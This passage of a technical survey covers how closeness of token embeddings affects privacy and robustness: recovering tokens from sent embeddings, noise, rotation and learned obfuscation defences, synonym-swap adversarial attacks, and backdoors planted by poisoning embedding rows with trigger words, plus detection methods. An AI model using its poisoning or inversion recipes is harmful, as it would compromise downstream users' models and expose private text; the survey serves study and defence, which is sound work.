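where P(v) is the probability that a language model gives v after the text recovered so far. For two equal rows, the second term is the same, so only the context matters. If the model gives u a probability 49 times that of v, and its probabilities are accurate, choosing u is right 98% of the time. The attacker can also rule out a token if the tokenizer would never have produced it next to its neighbours.

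Context helps less with numbers and names. If the tokens for two digits had equal rows, the surrounding text would rarely reveal which digit belonged in a phone number. Known exact collisions offer users little protection of this kind, because most probably involve all-zero rows, whose tokens are rare in ordinary text.

Federated learning can reveal which token occurred even when two tokens have equal embedding rows. In an untied model, the gradient of the input table is nonzero only in the rows of tokens in the batch. If a client also shares this gradient, an attacker can identify which of the two tokens occurred from the position of the nonzero row alone.

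## Hiding tokens by noise, rotation or merging

A client that sends embeddings to a server can hide its tokens by adding random noise to each vector, by rotating all vectors with a secret matrix, or by giving several tokens the same vector. These methods have different drawbacks, and the distance between token embeddings affects each one differently.

| Method | What it hides | What it costs | What close rows do |
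|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The exact vector | Less accurate predictions | Close tokens hide one another |
| Rotation | The coordinates of every vector | A private copy of the model for each client | They stay close, and the server can see it |
| Merging | Which of the merged tokens occurred | The model can't tell them apart either | Equal rows hide one another perfectly |

### Noise and metric differential privacy

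Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a randomized output can reveal about the input. Suppose the client turns an input x into a random output M(x) before sending it. In the strict local form, which Tsai and colleagues give as background to their own method, any two inputs x and x′ and any set O of outputs must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here ε is a privacy parameter, unrelated to the constant in RMSNorm, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, no output can be more than 1.11 times as likely for one token as for another. This makes "tumour" and "the" almost indistinguishable to the server, but also to the model.

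Metric differential privacy relaxes the requirement by multiplying ε by the distance between the inputs:

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Oluwaseyi Feyisetan and colleagues applied this idea to words in 2020. Their client adds noise to a word's vector and then sends the word whose vector is nearest to the result. Choosing that word uses only the noisy vector, so it can't weaken the guarantee.

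A suitable noise vector z has a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). If the server receives y, the densities of y given two possible rows x and x′ are proportional to e^(−ε‖y − x‖) and e^(−ε‖y − x′‖). By the triangle inequality, ‖y − x‖ and ‖y − x′‖ differ by at most ‖x − x′‖, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^(ε‖x − x′‖), as the definition requires.

The guarantee therefore depends on how close a token's neighbours are. With ε = 10, the ratio is at most 2.2 for two rows 0.08 apart, so the server learns little about which of them the client used. For two rows 1.4 apart, the limit is about 1.2 million, which is too high to give useful protection. If a token has no close neighbours, the guarantee doesn't strongly limit how well the server can distinguish it from any other token.

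The method is meant to make words with similar meanings hard to tell apart while preserving the general sense of the text. But most ordinary tokens in a language model have no very close neighbours. Even "now" and "Now" are typically about 1.1 row lengths apart, compared with 1.4 for unrelated words, so the guarantee is only a little stronger for two forms of a word than for two unrelated words. The tokens with the closest neighbours are mostly under-trained ones, such as those near GPT-J's average row.

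### The formal bound and the actual error

The bound covers the worst case, which in many dimensions is very different from the typical case. In 4,096 dimensions, this noise has an average length of 4,096/ε, and its component along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 64/ε. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and their rows are a distance D apart. The attacker's best guess is the nearer row, and by the error formula for nearest-neighbour inversion, this guess is wrong with probability about Q(εD/128). The privacy guarantee alone only limits the attacker's accuracy to at most e^(εD) / (1 + e^(εD)).

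| ε | Average length of the noise | Rows 1 apart: bound | Rows 1 apart: actual | Rows 0.08 apart: bound | Rows 0.08 apart: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 73% | 50.3% | 52% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 410 | 99.995% | 53% | 69% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 41 | 100% | 78% | 99.97% | 52% |
| 640 | 6.4 | 100% | 99.99997% | 100% | 66% |

At ε = 10, the bound allows the attacker to be almost certain which of two rows at distance 1 was used, but in practice the attacker does little better than guessing at random. The odds shift as far as the bound allows only when the noise points along the line through the two rows, which practically never happens in 4,096 dimensions. A typical observation shifts the odds between the two tokens by only about 17%. A large ε therefore doesn't show that the noise fails to hide tokens.

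The noise still has to be very long. At ε = 100, the attacker is wrong 22% of the time for rows at distance 1, but the noise is twenty times as long as a typical GPT-J row, so the vector that reaches the model is nearly all noise.

Repetition helps the attacker. If a name occurs 16 times and the attacker knows where, averaging the 16 vectors reduces the noise to a quarter. At ε = 100, this raises the attacker's accuracy from 78% to 99.9% for rows at distance 1. The formal guarantee also weakens, because the exponents for the separate positions add up. An attacker can also use the surrounding words, as *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025) does in its language-aware attack on obfuscated input embeddings.

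### What noise costs in practice

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) measured both the privacy and the usefulness of sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. It tested privacy by trying to reconstruct the sentences from their vectors with Vec2Text, and usefulness by classifying the sentences from the same vectors. Without noise, Vec2Text reproduced between 32% and 84% of the sentences word for word, depending on the dataset. With each type of noise in the table, Vec2Text reproduced almost none, but classification accuracy fell sharply.

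| Dataset | No noise | Gaussian noise | Noise for local differential privacy, ε = 4 | TextCrafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 95.5% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 76.0% |
| ADE (side effects of drugs) | 98.0% | 63.0% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.5% | 73.0% | 52.5% | 79.0% |
| AG News | 86.0% | 63.5% | 59.5% | 74.5% |

SST-2 has only two classes, so 52.5% is barely better than guessing. TextCrafter uses a trained network to choose the direction of the noise, which preserves more accuracy. The comparison slightly favours TextCrafter, because its noise has a length of exactly 2.5, while the Gaussian noise has a length of about 2.8. TextCrafter calls this length a privacy budget, but restricting how far a vector moves doesn't limit what it reveals. The results may differ for token embeddings, since a language model can use neighbouring tokens to make up for some of the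 noise.

Tsai and colleagues also vary the noise by direction. The user names a concept to protect, such as diseases, and a small network learns which coordinates of a sentence embedding reveal it. Those coordinates get most of the noise. In tests on six datasets, this method leaked less than uniform noise and preserved more accuracy on other tasks.

They prove that their guarantee equals the usual one up to constant factors, but those factors can be large. A coordinate that the network classifies as irrelevant can get as little as a thousandth of the usual noise. If the embeddings of two texts differ only in coordinates with that little noise, the exponent in the guarantee is 1,000 times as large. The protection therefore depends on how well the network chooses which coordinates get less noise.

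A client can also try to remove the effect of the noise from the server's reply. Yukhimchuk and colleagues cite a system that adds noise to token embeddings and corrects the output with a model on the user's device. This model has to grow with the server's model, which reduces the benefit of using a server.

### Rotation: the same computation in secret coordinates

An orthogonal matrix U rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. In ConjFormer, a system by Yukhimchuk and colleagues, the client keeps U secret and sends Ux instead of each embedding x. Comparing Ux with the rows of the public table doesn't reveal the token, because a random rotation in hundreds or thousands of dimensions leaves a vector nearly at right angles to its original direction.

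The server's model also has to work with rotated vectors, so the client changes the weights to match and uploads them once. For a weight matrix W, it chooses a second secret orthogonal matrix O and computes Ŵ = O W Uᵀ. Because UᵀU is the identity matrix,

Ŵ(Ux) = O W UᵀU x = O(Wx)

The server gets the correct result in another set of secret coordinates. In attention, the same matrix O rotates the query vector q and the key vector k. Their dot product determines the attention score, and (Oq) · (Ok) = q · k, so the scores don't change. Other matrices convert each layer's output back to the coordinates set by U.

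Activation functions act on each coordinate separately, so rotating before applying one generally gives a different result from rotating afterwards. At these points the client only shuffles the coordinates, since shuffling gives the same result before or after the activation.

RMSNorm causes a similar problem because it has a separate gain for each coordinate, so applying the gains before a rotation can give a different result from applying them after it. For example, a rotation by 90 degrees turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3). Both vectors have the same root mean square, so the division by it is left out here. Gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4), and rotating this gives (−4, 6). Applying the same gains after the rotation gives (−8, 3). With a gain of 2 for both coordinates, either order gives (−8, 6).

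ConjFormer therefore uses RMSNorm with a single gain. After this change, existing models recovered their original perplexity within 2,000 fine-tuning steps. For a model that already uses RMSNorm, the client could probably avoid retraining by multiplying each gain into the matching column of the next weight matrix, which would leave the computation unchanged before the rotation.

Rotary position encoding further restricts the secret matrix O for queries and keys, which may only rotate fixed pairs of coordinates. For an attention head with 64 coordinates, this leaves 32 secret angles, whereas an unrestricted rotation has 2,016 free parameters. The restriction doesn't apply to U.

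The client has to store the embedding and output tables and compute the output scores itself. In Llama 3.2 1B, one tied table serves as both and holds about 263 million numbers, roughly a fifth of the model. The server needs a separate copy of all the other weights for each key, so clients with different keys can't share one model in memory.

### How well ConjFormer worked

Yukhimchuk and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary and ConjFormer versions of four models on PubMed abstracts, then tried to recover tokens from the vectors sent to the server. Recovery counts as successful here if the true token is among the attacker's ten best guesses.

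| Model | Ordinary model, nearest-neighbour attack | ConjFormer, best attack | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8% | 1.0% | −0.07% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3% | 1.0% | +0.40% |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0% | 0.0% | −0.40% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8% | 1.3% | −1.00% |

The paper summarizes this as a fall in recovery from over 35% to at most 1.3%, with perplexity up by 0.4%. These figures come from different models. Recovery without the defence exceeded 35% only in the GPT-2 models, while the 1.3% is for Llama. The 0.4% is for GPT-2 Medium, the only model whose perplexity rose. When the researchers trained the models from scratch, ConjFormer raised perplexity by 0.1% to 2%.

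The attacks on ConjFormer did better than chance, although the paper calls them near-random. With 100 guesses per token, the best attack found 5.5% of tokens in GPT-2 Medium, while random guessing would find 0.2%. Each run tested only 128 tokens, so these small percentages are imprecise.

### Lengths and distances remain visible

Rotation alone offers very little protection if the embedding table is public. It preserves the length of each row, and most tokens have slightly different row lengths. An attacker can recover nearly 100% of tokens by matching these lengths against the public table. This attack wouldn't work on Gemma 4, whose rows all have the same length, but an attacker could still see the angles between rows.

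This attack recovered no tokens in any of the four models once the client had privately fine-tuned the embedding table. The defence therefore depends on keeping the table secret as well as the rotation.

Fine-tuning may protect the table less well in an untied model. This is an inference from how AdamW works and hasn't been tested on ConjFormer. Weight decay shrinks the input rows of all tokens missing from the private training text by the same factor. An attacker who works out this factor could match the lengths of these rows against the public table as before. An unusual name in a later prompt could be one of these tokens. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B have tied weights, so training changes all their rows and the experiments wouldn't have revealed this weakness.

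Rotation also preserves the distances between vectors. In models without position vectors, a repeated token always produces the same rotated vector, so the server can count how often each vector occurs. It can then guess that the most frequent vectors belong to tokens such as "the" and the comma, much as a codebreaker attacks a simple substitution cipher.

Rows that are unusually short or close together also stand out. If GPT-J's table were merely rotated, two different vectors only 0.08 apart would almost certainly belong to the thousand or so tokens near the average row. The server couldn't easily identify the two tokens, but it could infer that the text contained rare ones.

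Known text is even more dangerous, because an attacker who also knows the table can match each row x with its rotated version Ux, and each pair gives linear equations for U. In GPT-2 Small, 768 pairs with linearly independent rows determine U. Yukhimchuk and colleagues warn that reusing a key or revealing some of the text could allow stronger attacks than those they tested.

### Attacks that look for the rotation

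The server has both the public weights and the client's rotated ones. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, an attacker can search for the rotation that best aligns the two sets. One attack by Yukhimchuk and colleagues takes the query and key matrices of a single layer and estimates O and U in turn. A stronger attack multiplies the two rotated matrices:

Ŵ_Kᵀ Ŵ_Q = U W_Kᵀ W_Q Uᵀ

The matrix O cancels out, so every layer provides evidence about the same unknown U. This attack worked better than the other at first, but both became much less effective as fine-tuning continued. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.001, which they call relatively large, to move the weights far enough from the public ones. After fine-tuning, they measured perplexity only on PubMed, so it isn't clear how much the fine-tuning affected the models' abilities in other fields.

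The server can also identify tokens by their attention scores. It can run the model on a single received token and record one score for each attention head, which gives 144 numbers in GPT-2 Small. A new rotation doesn't change these numbers, so the server can collect them over many sessions. Further fine-tuning changes them, and it made matching much less accurate.

These results show that particular attacks failed on particular fine-tuned models, but they don't prove that the rotation is hard to find. Yukhimchuk and colleagues cite an attack that easily reversed an earlier defence by another group, because that defence left the differences between neighbouring coordinates of each vector unchanged.

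*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) mixes vectors from different positions instead of rotating their coordinates. If the rows of H are the hidden states for a text, the server receives AH, where A is a secret matrix. Because real hidden states have patterns that random vectors lack, the researchers trained a transformer with about 60 million parameters to attack the scheme.

Mixing hides the lengths of individual states, but if A is invertible, the rows of AH span the same space as the rows of H. For a text with fewer tokens than dimensions, an attacker could in principle test whether each candidate's vector lies in that space, as DAGER does with gradients. Adding decoy vectors would make the space larger and the test less selective.

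### Learned changes to embeddings

Learned obfuscation trains a network on the client to change the embeddings in ways that have little effect on the predictions of the server's model. *OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to produce a vector z that is nearly at right angles to the original embedding h but gives nearly the same predictions. The training loss penalizes changes in the predictions and any cosine similarity between z and h above a chosen limit. The network also takes a secret key as input, so the same prompt gives different vectors for different users.

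Cao and colleagues prove that such a vector exists if enough directions preserve the predictions. If c is the largest cosine similarity allowed, the share of such directions must exceed

2e^(−(d − 2)c²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions and c = 0.1, the required share is only 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, but the theorem doesn't show that real models reach it. If the predictions held only within 60 degrees of h, the share would be below 10⁻²⁵⁰. The argument for the method therefore depends on the trained network's results.

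Roopa and Roopa (2026), in *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models*, trained a similar network without a key for Qwen3.8-27B. On 1,490 multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, the net result of 68 correct answers becoming wrong and 45 wrong answers becoming correct. Nearly all the damage was to questions on which the model had been almost undecided.

For an average question, 30.1% of the token vectors were no longer closest to their original row. The figure was 59.7% on a set of short instructions similar to the training data. Weakening the transformation didn't improve the trade-off between hiding tokens and preserving answers. At 80% strength, it hid only 1.1% of tokens but still changed 48 answers from right to wrong. At half strength, it hid no tokens, since every vector stayed closest to its original row, but 33 answers still became wrong.

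The researchers then attacked their own system. They ran a copy of the network on chosen text and subtracted the original embeddings from the results. The differences lay mostly along a few directions. The researchers removed the 64 strongest directions from the intercepted vectors and the public table, then looked up the nearest row for each vector.

This recovered all 2,794 tokens in the short instructions, including the 59.7% that had seemed hidden. Removing 64 of 5,120 dimensions shortens the distance between two typical rows by less than 1%, so the tokens remain easy to tell apart. The attacker doesn't need the client's network, since copies from other training runs worked equally well in all 42 combinations tested.

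A secret key may prevent this attack. In tests of OSNIP reported by Roopa and Roopa, an adaptive attacker always succeeded against a version without a key. Against the keyed version, the attacker always succeeded with the correct key and never with the wrong one, so the protection depends on keeping the key secret.

The Stained Glass Transform combines learned changes with noise. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes it as a learned transformation that reduces mutual information, a measure of how much the noisy embeddings reveal about the originals. The transform's four developers also wrote *BeamClean*, so tests with that attack aren't independent. Roopa and Roopa's attack doesn't show that the transform is unsafe, because they tested a different system with its noise switched off. Noise spread over all dimensions would remain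 after the attacker removed the 64 directions.

### When hiding a token also hides it from the model

If the server produces a readable answer, that answer can reveal the token whatever happened to the embeddings. Suppose a prompt contains either token u or token v with equal probability, and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time for u and 10% of the time for v. An operator who sees the answer can guess the token correctly 90% of the time. In general, if P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of answer a for the two tokens, the operator can be right with probability

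1/2 + 1/4 · Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The operator can do no better than chance from the answer only if both tokens give the same probabilities for every answer. ConjFormer avoids this particular leak because the client computes the answer from a rotated hidden state.

Merging two tokens gives them identical input embeddings, so neither the server nor the model can distinguish them. Merging therefore works only when the task doesn't depend on the difference between them.

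The distinctions a model can lose with the least harm to its performance are seldom private. Schäfer and colleagues found that sharing rows between forms of a word raised perplexity only moderately, but such sharing would hide little more than capital letters, spaces and plurals. Merging the names of all cities would hide a user's location, but the model couldn't recommend a restaurant there. The client could replace a name with a neutral placeholder and restore it in the answer, which works if the right answer doesn't depend on the name.

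A less drastic method replaces each token with a similar one. *Token-Level Privacy in Large Language Models* (2025) describes STENCIL, in which the client averages a token's embedding with those of its neighbours, then sends the token closest to this average, excluding the original. STENCIL uses no randomness, so it offers no differential privacy. An attacker who knows the procedure can test which original text would have produced the received tokens. This test fails to distinguish two texts only if both produce exactly the same tokens.

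*Protecting Privacy in Classifiers by Token Manipulation* (2024) tests a version that averages over nine tokens. With the published settings, the original token contributes about half of the average and each of its immediate neighbours about 23%. Leaving out the original token made reconstruction much harder but also reduced the classifiers' performance.

### Do accidental collisions protect anyone?

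Accidental collisions hide very little because users rarely type the affected tokens. In Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, for example, the 62 reachable near-zero tokens made up about one in 31,000 tokens of Liu and colleagues' Telugu text. Their embedding rows aren't exactly equal, but even if they were, working out which of the 62 tokens occurred would take at most about 6 bits, so the collisions would hide at most 0.0002 bits per token of text. After further training, the model's perplexity on Telugu was about 13, or 3.7 bits per token, so the collisions would hide at most about 0.005% of the information in the text.

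The tiny rows also reveal information about the few users who do type these tokens. Without noise, a server that receives a vector of length 10⁻³⁶ can narrow the token from 131,072 candidates to 62, many of which are fragments of Telugu words. Even if the rows were equal and the server couldn't identify the exact fragment, it could still infer that the user was probably writing in Telugu.

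## Attacks that change or exploit the closeness of tokens

An attacker can use the distances between word vectors to change a model's answers as well as to recover text. One kind of attack replaces words in an input with close neighbours until a classifier gives the wrong label. Another alters rows of the embedding table so that a chosen word always triggers the label the attacker wants. Defenders can merge neighbouring words so that the model treats them identically, but the model then loses some accuracy on ordinary text. Most of the experiments use classifiers that are small by current standards.

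### Replacing words with their neighbours

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. The attack needs only the classifier's outputs. It picks a word and finds its eight nearest neighbours in GloVe, a public table of word vectors, excluding any more than 0.5 away. A language model selects the four that best fit the context, and the attack uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. A genetic algorithm then combines successful changes from different versions of the text.

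Words with opposite meanings often have close vectors because they occur in similar contexts. The researchers therefore used counter-fitted vectors, a version of GloVe adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

The classifier was 78% confident that a review containing the words "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" was negative. After the attack changed five words, including "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters", the classifier was 59.8% confident that the review was positive. The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and replaced 14.7% of the words on average. It succeeded 70% of the time on a second task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

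Newer attacks still use such neighbours. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) also combine a genetic algorithm with GloVe in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. *CluCERT* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one word with a synonym reverses a large language model's sentiment classification.

### Do the replacements preserve meaning?

Twenty volunteers read reviews altered by Alzantot and colleagues' attack, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) applied a stricter test to four attacks on Google's BERT model, asking whether each replacement preserved the passage's meaning. For TextFooler, the attack with the best ratings, only 24% of replacements scored above "somewhat agree".

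An attack usually needs several replacements, and all of them have to preserve the meaning. If each does so independently with probability 0.24, the chance that all do is about 6% for two replacements and 1.4% for three. Hauser and colleagues applied this calculation to the actual numbers of replacements and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

The two results are compatible because a review can still express the same verdict even if some of its sentences become odd. In an example from *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), an attack replaced "just" with "righteous", a neighbour that fits a different sense of "just", and produced "the story was righteous vain with flaws". GloVe has one vector for all senses of "just".

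A synonym swap can even change how people judge a text's sentiment. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports that human judgements stayed the same after a swap in 85% of original examples, and in 71% of examples constructed to make the classifier vulnerable to the swap.

### Why close vectors can lead to different labels

These neighbours are far from colliding, because a distance of 0.5 is 500,000 times the 10⁻⁶ tolerance for near-collisions. The attacker also measures this distance between GloVe embeddings, and the model under attack may place the same words at different distances.

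Closeness in the model's own table wouldn't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose that moving the input vectors by a total distance r changes the classifier's score by at most Lr. If the attacker replaces k words and each vector moves by at most δ, the total distance is at most δ√k, so the score changes by at most

Lδ√k

The label is safe only if the score is further than this from the point where the label changes. L can be very large in a deep network. If each of 12 layers can double a difference, L can reach 4,096.

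Small changes also add up. The log-odds of the negative label for the film review fell from ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 to ln(0.402/0.598) = −0.40, an average of 0.33 per replaced word. A single change of that size would have lowered the probability of the correct label only from 78% to 72%.

Testing every combination of replacements is impractical because a 20-word text with ten permitted synonyms per word has 11²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁰) versions. Certification methods instead calculate a limit on how much the score can change across all versions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both define the permitted synonyms as a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed Euclidean distance.

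### Merging synonyms as a defence

If all permitted replacements for a word have the same vector as the word itself, replacing it can't change the model's answer, by the same argument as for equal input rows. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this in its Synonym Encoding Method, which replaces each word with a code for its group of synonyms before the text reaches the classifier.

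The method goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. For each word without a code, it finds up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. If any of them have codes, the word takes the code of the closest neighbour that has one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The method then gives the same code to all the word's neighbours that don't have one yet.

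The order in which the method processes words affects which words share a code. Suppose words A, B, C and D lie on a line at positions 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If the method starts with A and then D, B gets A's code and C gets D's code. B and C then have different codes although they are neighbours, so an attacker can still gain from swapping them. If the method processes the words in the order A, B, C, D, all four get A's code, although A and D are 1.2 apart.

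The table shows BERT's accuracy with and without merging. The attack is PWWS, which starts with the words that most affect the classifier's confidence.

| Dataset | Ordinary text, BERT | Ordinary text, merged | Under attack, BERT | Under attack, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 92.3% | 89.5% | 40.7% | 89.3% |
| AG's News | 94.6% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7% | 76.2% | 34.3% | 66.8% |

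The remaining drop on Yahoo! Answers, from 76.2% to 66.8%, shows that some attacks still replace a word with one from a different group. The test probably favours the defence, because Wang and colleagues took the synonyms for all methods from the same vectors that define the groups. An attacker with a different list of synonyms would make such replacements more often.

Merging lowers accuracy only slightly here because the classifiers don't need fine distinctions between words. Replacing 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary ones lowered another classifier's accuracy by only 2.4%. A model that has to predict the exact next word could lose more accuracy from merging.

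Hauser and colleagues later wrote that the method works well but "impedes the expressiveness of the network". *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) criticizes the method for needing an extra encoding stage and allowing only fixed substitutions.

Hauser and colleagues' defence keeps the vectors separate. They train the classifier on texts with some words replaced by neighbours, then add up its scores on eight randomly altered copies of each new text. On news articles, this cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 94.6% to 93.8%. Unlike exact merging, the defence gives no guarantee for any particular replacement. The tests also assumed that the defender knew the attacker's similarity threshold.

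### Merging words that share a typo

In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) merge words to protect against deliberate typos. In each word, their attacker can add, delete or change one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but must keep the first and last letters. Even a four-word sentence, "the movie was miserable", then has 431,842,320 possible versions.

The method groups words by shared typos, not by embedding distance. For example, "aut" could be a typo of both "at" and "aunt", so the simplest version puts both words in one group. Chains of shared typos can make such groups very large. A second version therefore balances stability (a word's typos lead to few different codes) against fidelity (different words get different codes).

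Jones and colleagues measure the loss of fidelity by the squared distance between each word's vector and the average for its group, with both the average and the total weighted by word frequency. They use vectors that are 1 in the word's own position and 0 elsewhere, so all words are equally far apart. For two words with frequencies a and b, the cost of merging works out as

2ab / (a + b)

The method assigns a penalty of 0.01 to merging two words that each make up 1% of the text. If one of them makes up only 0.001%, the penalty is about 500 times lower. The method therefore tends to merge rare words with common ones and keep common words apart.

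The model receives each group's most frequent word, and a misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The table gives average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks.

| System | Ordinary text | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| BERT with a typo corrector | 78.2% | at most 35.3% |
| BERT with the simplest groups | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

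The attack on the first two systems tried only a small share of the possible typos, so their worst-case accuracy could be lower than measured. For the merged systems, the researchers could check nearly every case exactly, because a sentence's many misspelled versions usually reduce to a few encodings. With balanced groups, all versions shared one encoding in 66% of film-review sentences but only 25% of examples from a textual entailment task, and the model must then give every version the same answer. For the remaining examples, the researchers had to run the model on each possible encoding to see whether the answer changed.

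### Poisoned rows

People who download a model usually trust its embedding table. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that an attacker can publish a version of BERT with a backdoor that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. The backdoor can survive the victim's fine-tuning on clean data.

The researchers chose five rare strings, such as "cf", as triggers. They found ten words typical of the target label, averaged their embedding rows and replaced every trigger's row with the average. For a sentiment classifier, the ten words would include positive ones such as "great". Because the triggers are rare, fine-tuning hardly changes their rows. The researchers also trained the rest of the model to respond to the triggers.

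After the victim fine-tuned the model, adding a trigger made the classifier label every negative film review in the test set as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. When fine-tuning used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the triggers still changed 63.1% of labels. Replacing the embedding rows without the additional training changed 38.6% of labels, while the same strings changed 6.3% in a clean model.

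Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only the trigger word's row in the embedding matrix of a trained BERT classifier. They used gradient descent to find a vector that produces the target label in almost any context. In film reviews, the trigger always produced that label, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.55%. The change can't affect text without the trigger, because the classifier doesn't use that row to process it. The attack also worked when they optimized the vector on Wikipedia text instead of film reviews.

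In a language model with tied weights, the altered row would also change the trigger's score as a possible next token after every text, so the attack would be less isolated.

An attacker can also change which words are neighbours by adding text to the corpus used to train word vectors, as *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) describes. One such change can affect many models that use the vectors.

### Detecting a poisoned row

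If the original model is available, comparing its embedding table with the suspect model's immediately exposes the attack by Yang and colleagues, since only one of BERT's 30,522 rows differs. A checksum shows that a file has changed but not where, and neither method helps if the original publisher is the attacker.

The comparison is harder if the publisher claims to have fine-tuned the model, because ordinary training changes many rows. But the rows for rare words should change least, so a large change in one of them is suspicious.

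Without a clean copy, a defender can look for unexpected neighbours. This should work for averaged rows, according to a calculation that nobody appears to have tested on these models. Suppose the ten words typical of the target label have rows of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 between any two. Their average then has a cosine similarity of

√((1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10) ≈ 0.68

with each of them. The trigger is therefore closer to all ten words than they are to one another, which is odd for a string such as "cf". The five triggers also start with identical rows. If the attacker only replaces the rows, a search for exact duplicates would find them in the published model. Further training on the triggers would probably separate the rows.

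Neither check is likely to find the row that Yang and colleagues altered. They chose its new values by optimization, so it needn't be near any other row, and they kept its original length.

Testing the model's behaviour is a more direct way to find triggers. Kurita and colleagues insert each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and count how often the label changes. The triggers for sentiment and toxicity stood out because they were rare words that changed an unusually large share of labels. The spam triggers were harder to see because the spam attack was less successful. With 100 sample texts, the test takes about 3 million classifications for BERT. Triggers made of several tokens are much harder to find this way, since BERT's vocabulary has 466 million possible pairs of tokens.

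*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) trains only the embedding layer on the suspect data and flags the tokens whose rows change most. A trigger probably stands out because it predicts the target label by itself, so its row gets large updates in a consistent direction. The method then replaces values in the flagged rows with values from the padding token's row. If it overwrote several rows completely, their tokens would collide.

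A backdoor can be outside the embedding matrix, so checking embedding rows isn't enough to find one. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) describes placing backdoors in a model's first layers, where they survive fine-tuning. Many newer detectors don't examine embedding rows. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one that looks for attention heads focused on a trigger and another that uses only the final layer's scores.

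*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a LoRA adapter's changes to attention weights in 20 numbers. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated clean from poisoned adapters with 100% accuracy in three model families. It would miss a change confined to the embedding table, because none of the 20 numbers depends on that table.

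Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that searches the weights for the trigger itself. In two small models, the method's top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker had adapted to the method, it found none of the 16 triggers.

In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), an AI agent inspected the weights of models that process images and text, without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged every model with a backdoor and no clean ones. One sign of a backdoor was that altered weights pointed along the output rows of target words such as "Safe". The test covered only backdoors made with the paper's own method, so the result may not hold for others.

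### Vectors that no text can produce

An attacker who can change an input vector directly isn't limited to the rows of the table. Let g be the gradient of the wrong label's score with respect to one token's vector. A small step of length r along g raises the score by about r‖g‖. Replacing token u with token v moves the vector by w = E[v] − E[u] and raises the score by roughly

g · w = ‖g‖ ‖w‖ cos φ

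where φ is the angle between w and the gradient. If the possible replacements in BERT lay in random directions, the highest cosine among 30,522 of them in 768 dimensions would be about 0.16. A free step would then have about six times the effect of the best replacement of the same length. With only ten synonyms to choose from, the factor would be about 18. Real rows aren't random and real replacements are large steps, so these figures are only a rough guide.

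Under the half-distance rule for nearest-neighbour inversion, small enough continuous changes to the vectors disappear when someone converts them back to text. Jones and colleagues point out that gradient methods have another problem with text, because a typo can change the number of tokens in a word, whereas a gradient step moves a fixed number of vectors.

A continuous attack can therefore succeed even if no text has the same effect. A guarantee for every vector within a given distance covers all the tokens there, but it may be stricter than necessary, because most of those vectors aren't the embedding of any token.

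Continuous changes matter in practice when an attacker can send vectors to the model or edit its embedding table. In split inference, a malicious client can send the server any vector. The server could reject vectors that match no row of the table, but this check would also reject embeddings that honest clients had hidden with noise or a secret rotation. With a poisoned row, a continuous attack can be carried out through text. The vector that Yang and colleagues found belonged to no token in the original model, but once it is in the table, anyone can select it by typing the trigger.
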